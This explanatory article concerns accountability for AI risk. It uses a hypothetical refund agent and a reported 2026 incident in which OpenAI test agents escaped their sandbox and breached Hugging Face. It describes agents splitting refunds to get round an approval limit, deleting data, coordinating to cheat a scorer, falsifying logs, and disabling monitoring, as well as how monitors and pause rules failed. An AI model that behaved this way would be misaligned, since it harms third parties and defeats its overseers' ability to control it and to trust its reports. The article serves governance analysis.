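# Accountability for AI system risk when safety and security reviews both fail

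## What owning the risk of an AI system means

Accountability for AI risk is the part of AI governance that deals with who must answer when an AI system does harm. Organisations that build or buy AI systems usually check them in two ways before use. A safety review checks whether the system may cause harm through its own behaviour, including misaligned behaviour, which departs from what its makers intended. A security review checks whether the system and its surroundings can withstand attack and misuse, and whether the system can be kept within its limits. When a system does harm anyway, both sets of reviewers can often show that they did their work, and it may turn out that nobody had settled who was responsible for deciding that the system was fit to use.

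AI agents have made the problem harder. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions over several steps, such as updating a database or making a payment. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, cautions in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that having many parties handle different stages of an agent's life diffuses accountability among them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), named "accountability gaps" among the risks that agents bring when it announced joint guidance with allied agencies.

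Suppose an online retailer is about to launch a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A supplier provides the language model, and the retailer's engineers wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system. The instructions allow refunds of up to £100, and anything larger needs a human supervisor's approval.

### What the two reviews examine

The usual distinction between safety and security is intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's avoidance of unintended harm under uncertain conditions, and security as its resilience against deliberate attack. They compare the two to sending a message down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, lets the receiver notice accidental damage. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so the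 sender needs a code made with a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

The retailer's safety reviewers would check whether the agent promises refunds that the policy forbids or turns away customers who are owed money. The security reviewers would start by identifying what is worth stealing, who might want to steal it and what weakness could let them in. They would try to get the agent to pay a fraudster, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting text that overrides the agent's instructions.

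Suppose a customer has posted back a £240 coat and politely asks for a refund. The agent requests approval, but the approval tool expects a member of staff at a screen and returns an error. The agent then issues three £80 refunds, each under the limit. A supervisor would have checked whether the coat had reached the warehouse, and it had not.

No one attacked anything or meant harm, so this is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition. But a limit on permissions failed, and keeping a system within its limits is ordinarily security work. Each team therefore has a decent reason to think the other is handling the problem.

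Such failures are easy enough to produce. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 402 published "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that equip an agent for a particular job. In about three in ten, requests that an ordinary user might make led the agent to break a safety rule in the skill's own instructions. One skill for managing documents required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before any deletion. That phrase has no clear meaning for a program working alone, and the agent ran the delete command with a flag that suppresses the confirmation prompt. In another test, the documented publishing command did not exist, so the agent went directly to the web service and published the document without confirmation. Li and colleagues also describe sequences of steps that are safe individually but break a rule when combined, as with the three refunds.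 Defences against prompt injection do not help, because the requests contain nothing malicious.

Their tool searched for requests that would cause a violation, so the figure counts skills that can fail in this way, not how often they fail in daily use. Still, a retailer could not rely on general safety scores to predict such failures. *AcademiClaw* (May 2026) tested six models, which scored within about ten points of one another on each of four safety measures but 53 points apart on the fifth, which was keeping within the boundaries of their workspace. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a coding agent at the small software company PocketOS deleted the firm's live database in April 2026 while trying to fix a credential problem.

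### Four senses of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the three refunds has several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) rewrite the question as a statement with blanks, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be something the AI system did or failed to do, a human decision, action or omission, or a consequence such as a financial loss. They take four senses of "is responsible for" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

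| Sense | What has to be true | The three refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a necessary part of some set of conditions that sufficed to bring about O | The agent; the engineer who wrote the £100 limit only as an instruction; whoever built the approval tool |
| Role | O falls within A's tasks or duties | The staff who maintain the payment connection; the reviewers, for testing it |
| Moral | A was a cause of O, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. For blame, A must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care | Perhaps a manager who knew that the approval tool was failing and launched anyway |
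| Legal liability | In negligence: A owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty | Nobody yet, since only the retailer has lost money. Had the agent paid a stranger, the unpaid customer might have a claim against the retailer |

A party usually has to be a cause of an outcome to be blamed or held liable for it, but being a cause is never enough by itself. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) points out that the law can hold one party liable for another's act even when the first party did nothing to cause it. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but in the framework of Porter and colleagues it cannot bear blame or liability. Naming the AI system as the responsible party therefore leaves the last two rows of the table, blame and liability, empty.

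Much confusion comes from treating cause and blame as the same thing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. The paper leaves open whether the fault lies with the person who asked, the agent, or the owner, who had not set up access controls. All three helped cause the deletion, but only the two people can be to blame for it, and the owner's share of the blame depends on whether the owner could have foreseen it.

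A role-responsibility should be clearly stated, suited to its setting, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the retailer repairs its approval tool and then expects one supervisor to check 400 refunds an hour, the role is not achievable. The supervisor becomes what the literature calls a "liability sink", the nearest human, who takes the blame for decisions made by people higher up. Porter and colleagues give the example of the safety driver in the 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, who was the only one held criminally liable.

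Accountability sits beside these four senses. The accountable person is the one who must answer for a decision and its results, whoever did the work. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call this answerability: it is fair to ask such a person for a justification, and a good enough justification means no blame follows. They chose the idea with safety engineering in mind, where people need to report problems without fear. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something harsher, the condition of deserving blame.)

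A risk owner is a named person who has the authority to accept, reduce or refuse a given risk, and who answers for that choice. The retailer might list its head of customer service as risk owner for the refund agent, but if only the chief executive can delay the launch, the head of customer service does not own the risk, despite having to answer for the consequences.

Some risk is always left to own after all safeguards are in place, and this is called the residual risk. For example, even if the engineers repair the approval tool and put a daily cap into the payment system itself, where the agent cannot get round it, some wrong refunds will still go out. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a stated residual risk. A sign-off record is a dated document, made before use, showing who approved which version of the system, on what evidence and with what residual risk. Sign-off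 records have much the same two uses as safety cases, the structured arguments for a system's safety that engineers submit to regulators. Ryan and colleagues describe safety cases as a way to settle duties in advance and as evidence in court after an accident.

### How a review fails

An accident can happen because reviewers missed a danger, or because they reported it and managers overruled them. The two cases may look identical from outside, but they require different fixes and raise questions about different people's decisions.

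The retailer's reviewers would miss the split refund if they only read the agent's instructions and never ran the agent with a broken approval tool. Reading is a weak test here. Before their experiment, Li and colleagues had a separate language model assess the document skill's safety rules, and it rated them clear and well written. In the other kind of failure, the reviewers run the agent, see split refunds in a handful of test conversations and report them. The launch manager reads the report but launches anyway to be in time for the Christmas sale.

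The political theorist Dennis Thompson holds that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A manager whose reviewers missed the danger will therefore plead ignorance, and one who overruled them will plead compulsion, saying there was no choice about the date. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, limits both excuses. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. Officials who say they had no choice generally mean that they disliked their options. In Thompson's example, regulators perhaps had to permit deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to require more spending on safety. Similarly, the launch manager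 could have launched with refunds switched off.

Sometimes the reviewers find the danger and nobody overrules them, but the finding sits in an appendix that never reaches the launch manager. The 2023 paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues draws on earlier research that sorts failures of role-responsibility into duties nobody assigned, duties assigned twice and duties nobody communicated. Here one would ask whose task it was to bring the finding to the launch manager.

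### Why ownership goes missing

The oldest explanation is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem in government and argued that the usual answers, blaming the hierarchy or blaming the collective, both distort what responsibility means. His later work explains that individual punishment falls on some people who could not have prevented the harm, while holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He also rejects the defence "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible.

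Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits it for machine learning. Nissenbaum listed three barriers to accountability besides many hands: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Ryan and colleagues doubt that the excuse that bugs are inevitable can succeed where lives are at stake, because most safety regulators already require developers to look for bugs and document the search. They concede that compelling evidence is much harder to produce for a machine-learning system.

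Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers. In a responsibility void, several people's actions together produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If no one at the retailer could have foreseen how the limit and the faulty approval tool would combine, the split refund is a responsibility void. A company with thorough paperwork is probably more prone to fragmentation, where one manager answers for the limit, another answers for the tool, and nobody answers for the launch.

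Reviewers who advise but do not decide make this worse. The retailer's safety lead sends a report and thinks the launch manager now owns the risk, while the launch manager thinks the safety review has dealt with it. One financial services leader told Corey Minard and Julie DeMuth Mellendorf of the consultancy Crowe, "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk."

Relying on the supplier creates another gap. The supplier tested its model without seeing the retailer's £100 limit, and the retailer may assume that a tested model is a safe one. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that checking components one by one overlooks harms that arise from their interactions. The law does not automatically close the gap. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that existing duties attach to particular roles and sectors, which do not correspond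 neatly to an agent's whole chain of work. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators tend to look to the company that deploys the agent for accountability, but the governance practitioners interviewed for that study found it hard to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions. Singapore's framework advises companies to agree with outside parties, including model developers, on how to divide risk, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

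The people harmed by an AI agent's mistakes may not be the people who chose to launch it. If the agent wrongly refuses a £60 refund, the customer loses the money, while the manager who launched it may earn a bonus for cutting call-centre costs. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes a similar imbalance between firms in open marketplaces for agent components. Testing how components behave together benefits every firm, but only the firm that does the testing pays for it, so without a legal requirement each firm does best by spending nothing. The problem is easier to solve inside a single company, because senior management can charge the cost of failures to the team that chose to launch the agent.

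### One owner or shared accountability

People who agree on this diagnosis propose different remedies, and some want a named person or group to be responsible. Thompson proposes that organisations designate overseers with precisely defined duties to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect those duties, it is clear whom to hold to account, even when many people contributed to the disaster. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* have a more immediate reason for wanting a named owner. They fear agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off.

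Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, argue that looking for a single owner is a mistake. AI risk changes with the use, the data and the business decision involved, and no single function sees all of it, so a sole owner tends to own it only on paper: "A name in a box does not equal a control." They would divide the work. The business unit would answer for performance and whether the use is appropriate, the technology team for monitoring and testing, the legal or compliance team for regulation and fairness, and the risk team for tracking incidents. They insist that this division means enforceable decision rights, with settled rules on who may start, pause, stop or restart an activity, and they want someone assigned to every handoff between teams. Their argument deserves an answer, even though their evidence is experience and webinar remarks rather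 than a comparison of companies, and their firm sells help with AI governance.

The Knight Institute essay is sometimes closer to this view, since it calls for outside experts to help manage risk whether or not they own or control the system. But a single risk owner can still consult as many people as the risk requires.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Minard and Mellendorf want companies to decide in advance who can stop what, and under which conditions, which amounts to naming people. The positions still differ on whether the decision to launch can be split. It is hard to see how it could be, because someone has to weigh the risk as a whole. Four teams at the retailer could each accept their own share of the risk in good faith and all miss the split refund, because it arises from the combination of their parts.

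Supporters of shared ownership are right, though, that a single owner may not understand payments, language models and consumer law well enough to do more than sign what the reviewers submit. Thompson wants overseers who are both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that inside knowledge often comes from the relationships that compromise independence. The most defensible arrangement is probably to make one named person responsible for the launch and give several others the power to halt it. At the retailer, the head of customer service would sign off on the launch, and an engineer on the payments team could switch off refunds at any hour without asking first.

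## OpenAI's July 2026 test, in which alignment and security controls both failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in, the earliest in May.

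Most public information about who saw those signs comes from a technical report that OpenAI wrote about itself, with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike, and published on 26 August 2026. The report traces the agents' actions to the minute but gives much less detail about the people involved.

### The test and its controls

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The tests were internal use, which means running a model inside the company that built it without releasing it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by three outside researchers, about 1,200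 agents used a message board they had improvised on a shared server, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Security depended on the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents' commands ran. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, that it had tested and validated the sandbox. The validation missed previously unreported flaws in the shared server that supplied the agents with software packages.

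OpenAI had left most of its alignment controls out of the test. The test ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that help keep its products within bounds, and without chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was already using such monitoring on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work.

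OpenAI had a sound reason for some of this. It wanted to know the most a model could do before deciding what safeguards its products needed, and a model that refuses to hack scores badly on a hacking test whatever its ability. After the incident, the company found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. By a crude estimate, that would still leave seven attackers out of 700, but agents drew one another in through the board, so with fewer at the start there might have been no attack at all.

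With those safeguards off, the test's safety depended almost entirely on the sandbox. Whoever chose to run the test that way needed to know whether the sandbox was working, and by early July several people at OpenAI had reason to think it was not.

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's investigators later dated the agents' first stray file on the server to 20 April and the first message to 12 May. The company does not report that anyone noticed either at the time.

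On 26 May, agents in training runs reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. Around that date, according to OpenAI, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team, and it does not say whether the team could have stopped a training run or whether it told anyone.

The sighting mattered because the research model behind the break-in was trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available to it, and training reinforces whatever earns a model its reward. OpenAI believes this training reinforced improvised collaboration between agents and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them during the tests. Halting the training in May might therefore have kept the model from learning to use a leak, as well as closing the existing one.

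A month later the agents had moved on to ExploitGym, and on 26 June they gained administrator control of the server. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call response staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

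OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps tracing the alarm to a known hacking test was reassuring, since hacking is expected in such a test. It is also unclear who made the decision. "Advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, but OpenAI does not identify who received the advice or who could have overruled it and stopped the run. The on-call staff may have had the power to stop the test and chosen not to use it. Or the team running the test may have had that power and taken the advice as clearance, much as the retailer's launch manager assumed that the safety review had dealt with the risk.

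Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server out late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found evidence that somebody had administrator control, including an unauthorised user account and altered settings. Their colleagues had not found this evidence on 27 June. The responders opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July the company had blocked the routes it knew about, started a rebuilt server and reported one of the flaws to JFrog, the developer of the server software. The responders plainly had authority over the server, but it is not clear whether they had any over the test.

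They worked competently on the part of the problem they could see. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand the messages between agents. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain why this information did not reach those leaders. The blog post mentions the sighting in May but omits the alert of 27 June and the advice that followed it. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the board, which was the most visible clue.

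OpenAI restarted the tests two days after staff found that the server the sandbox relied on was compromised. The technical report's sentence on the restart, "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7," does not name who approved it. Of all the decisions in the incident, this is the one for which a name would be most useful. Whoever approved the restart could presumably have kept the tests off until staff understood what the agents had been doing, or switched on the monitoring that the company already used elsewhere. OpenAI does not mention whether anyone considered either option, or whether anyone working on alignment took part in the decision.

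The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Even so, an alert that early would have reached people who could still have prevented the break-in, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

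### The link to Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was affected.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the server. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the same incident.

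On 27 June and again in July, a security monitoring tool raised the alarm and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but they stopped the test only in July. OpenAI does not explain whether the July responders had authority that the on-call staff had lacked in June, or whether they faced something that looked worse. The June staff needed the authority to stop the test, unless they already had it, in which case they needed better information or a lower threshold for using it.

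OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. Authority to stop a model is of limited use to someone who can't find everywhere it is running. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every use of that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main one. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had little traffic.

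### What the outside investigators could examine

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to OpenAI's offices. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, joined them under contract. They spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. The visit was planned to last two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back to address gaps and questions about the data that they had raised in their drafts.

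METR found that the attack grew out of a joint effort by the agents to cheat the test's automatic scorer. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for a general way to pass. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway. This makes the agents a cause of the break-in, but an AI system cannot bear blame, so any blame belongs to the people who ran the test.

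The investigators reported almost nothing about those people, who were outside their brief. OpenAI set the period for them to examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the sighting in May and the response of 19 July. The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fall within it, but METR had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, nearly all about the models and their behaviour. The effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. METR had itself called for wider inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies dealt with the causes. It expected such work to take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

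The findings still have value despite the narrow brief. METR took no fee, though it accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and METR states that every important redaction is marked. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

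The investigators also acknowledge that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. The most important fact for deciding who answers for the tests is that METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and had no mandate to check it. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

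### Neither a safety incident nor a security incident

OpenAI says it responded slowly because agents can misbehave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It adds that recognising such behaviour can require people from several teams, including alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training).

This explains the events of 27 June rather well. A security responder looks for intruders, and there were none that day because the activity came from the company's own test. A safety reviewer might ask how the model could harm the public, but this model had no public users. Both could have dropped the matter in good conscience. The two reviews missed the retailer's three refunds in the same way.

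It explains 5 July less well. By then the responders were treating the event as a security incident, which it was by any definition, but they lacked a fact that colleagues in at least one other group already knew. Better categories might not have brought them that fact. Someone needed to be responsible for telling them, and there is little sign in OpenAI's account that anyone was.

There was more than one kind of failure. The people who validated the sandbox missed the danger. In late May a team saw part of it, but the finding did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. On 27 June responders found much of it and judged it tolerable. Nothing OpenAI has published shows a manager overruling a reviewer who wanted to stop, but OpenAI has described so few of the decisions that this may have happened.

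### The new rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its main organisational remedy is to add a protocol for misalignment. The protocol will set severity levels and specify which behaviour must be escalated at each level, such as unauthorised coordination between agents or attempts to get round a boundary. It will also clarify which teams must take part in the response and who decides on consequential steps, such as pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying outside parties and approving a restart.

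Chain-of-thought monitors now alert security and research staff, and OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and whoever answers can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

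The 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep a test running. In June, a test apparently continued unless somebody found a good enough reason to stop it. Now a test is supposed to stop after a severe alert unless somebody can show that the alert was false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so on a plain reading the rule would have required staff to pause the test.

That assumes the rule would have applied. OpenAI applies it to the monitors that read a model's reasoning, but the June alert came from a network monitoring tool. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, and someone has to decide in advance whether scanning inside a research network qualifies. As OpenAI automates more of the response, whoever sets these thresholds will make more of the decision.

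The rule also depends on monitors seeing what the agents do. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all in small and obvious trials. OpenAI found that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two may be describing different records, but this is worth checking before a pause rule relies on those logs.

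OpenAI's blog post promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but neither the post nor the technical report states those rules. In August both described much of the protocol as work in progress, and the parts on ownership refer to teams, whereas a risk owner has to be a person. Every paged responder can now end an experiment, but OpenAI has not publicly named anyone as accountable for the decision to run its tests.

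OpenAI has shown that someone there can stop work on a large scale. By late August it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. But the people who ordered that pause did so after a break-in at another company. It is harder for an employee on call on a Saturday, as 27 June was, to interrupt an expensive test over an alert that has an innocent-looking explanation.

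### Sign-off for a model that nobody meant to release

In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the main model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release publicly. This may reassure customers, but it also removes the obvious place to look for an accountable person, the release sign-off, because no launch was planned.

GPT-5.6 Sol was different because OpenAI sold it to the public. But a sign-off covers a particular version under particular conditions. Approval for the public product would have rested on evidence about a model with its safeguards running, and the agents in the test ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. That approval would not have shown whether it was wise to run the model without those classifiers.

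An internal model can still affect products if it is used as a teacher, producing training material for other models. OpenAI now plans alignment checks for models that it never releases but uses internally or as teachers. METR did not investigate whether the research model might eventually have affected products this way.

OpenAI has not published any approval of the test runs. Its technical report and blog post do not identify anyone who authorised ExploitGym or its restart, and they do not mention a document in which anyone accepted the risk, though one may exist. The technical report mentions the company's standing safety bodies only as reviewers of the investigation and the remedies, after the event.

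A sign-off record written before the June runs might have stated which model was to run and which safeguards were off. It would also have noted that the agents could reach a shared server, that some would work for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The unsolved tasks mattered because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. If the team that saw disallowed internet access in May had contributed, the record would have included that access too. The residual risk would then have been that agents might leave the sandbox, with recent evidence that some already had.

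A record made on 7 July would have been even more pointed, because its signer would have had to state that responders had discovered an administrator-level compromise of the server two days earlier, and explain why they thought it would not happen again.

A signature could not have revealed flaws that nobody had yet discovered. The signer would not have learned about the message board either, unless signing prompted somebody to ask around. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July might well have signed, in good faith, a document that was accurate about what they knew and wrong about the danger. It would still have been a dated record of what a named person had been told, which is much the same thing California's lawyers now want to establish in court.

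### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads its facts "based on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but has yet to prove them. The claims were still allegations in early December.

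The state's central allegation is that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Missing the signs may have been careless, but ignoring them would mean that OpenAI knew about them and went ahead. The state leans towards the second reading elsewhere in the complaint, where it blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

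OpenAI's publications contain some of the state's best material. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post of the same day uses "should" instead of "could". OpenAI's investigators also found that an agent in a training run had used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential as early as 13 May. Agents used six such credentials on 26 May, although the company has no evidence connecting this second episode to the later attack.

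OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation. A court might accept that nobody could have predicted this particular break-in, but OpenAI could have known about each factor. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, OpenAI had trained the model for persistence, and its staff had seen the message board. Dennis Thompson's test of whether mistakes of that kind were probable would therefore be harder for OpenAI to meet than a test of whether anyone foresaw this one, though California law need not adopt Thompson's test.

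According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the figure that drew the most attention. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, by the state's account, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. In July, OpenAI had reported a "small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services, and nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements could be true if most of the 80 incidents were minor. The state argues, in effect, that outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

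The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and that it told Hugging Face the next day whose agents were involved. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert, so even by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face noticed first.

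Bonta relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state uses it mainly to challenge the gap it sees between OpenAI's safety promises and its conduct. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Under it, the California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. California also has a new law written specifically for the most advanced AI models, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

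The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of this size. The state may count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, but the orders are probably the more serious threat. They could put OpenAI's testing under a judge's supervision. The company now sets its own rules and reports on them when it chooses. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state doubts those rules partly because OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and the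 30-minute pause depends on both the alerts and the monitoring.

OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company's spokesperson listed what it had done since July, including stronger safeguards, notices to the affected organisations, the technical report and a separate independent report. OpenAI may be right about the industry, but a danger that every laboratory knows about is also easier to foresee. METR wrote the independent report and, by agreement, did not examine the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident, which are the two things the state complains of.

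The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", placeholders for parties whom the state may identify later. The complaint names no executive, researcher or on-call staff member. By contrast, Florida's attorney general named the chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside the company in a June suit over harm to consumers from a released product. If California's case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state can ask who gave the advice on 27 June, who received it and who approved the restart.

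## OpenAI's launch approvals since GPT-4

OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind the July break-in, so no release approval covered it. Models that OpenAI does release go through an approval process, and arguments about that process date back to GPT-4, released in March 2023.

### The safety board shared with Microsoft

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in the company, set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft described the procedures in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Any model that reached a capability threshold agreed by the two companies needed a review before its first release. Staff gave the board detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed this way.

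There should therefore be a written record of which GPT-4 features the joint board approved. OpenAI's directors seem to have relied on Altman's word. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes this account to a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who drew on insiders' accounts.

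The Journal also reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Windows Central, which relayed the story, an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

In May 2026, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said Altman once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that lawyers asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no".

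Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, with no safety review. Murati's answer does not establish that, because Altman could have been wrong about the lawyers even if the model had been reviewed. Musk also owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI has argued that the suit is mainly an attempt to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

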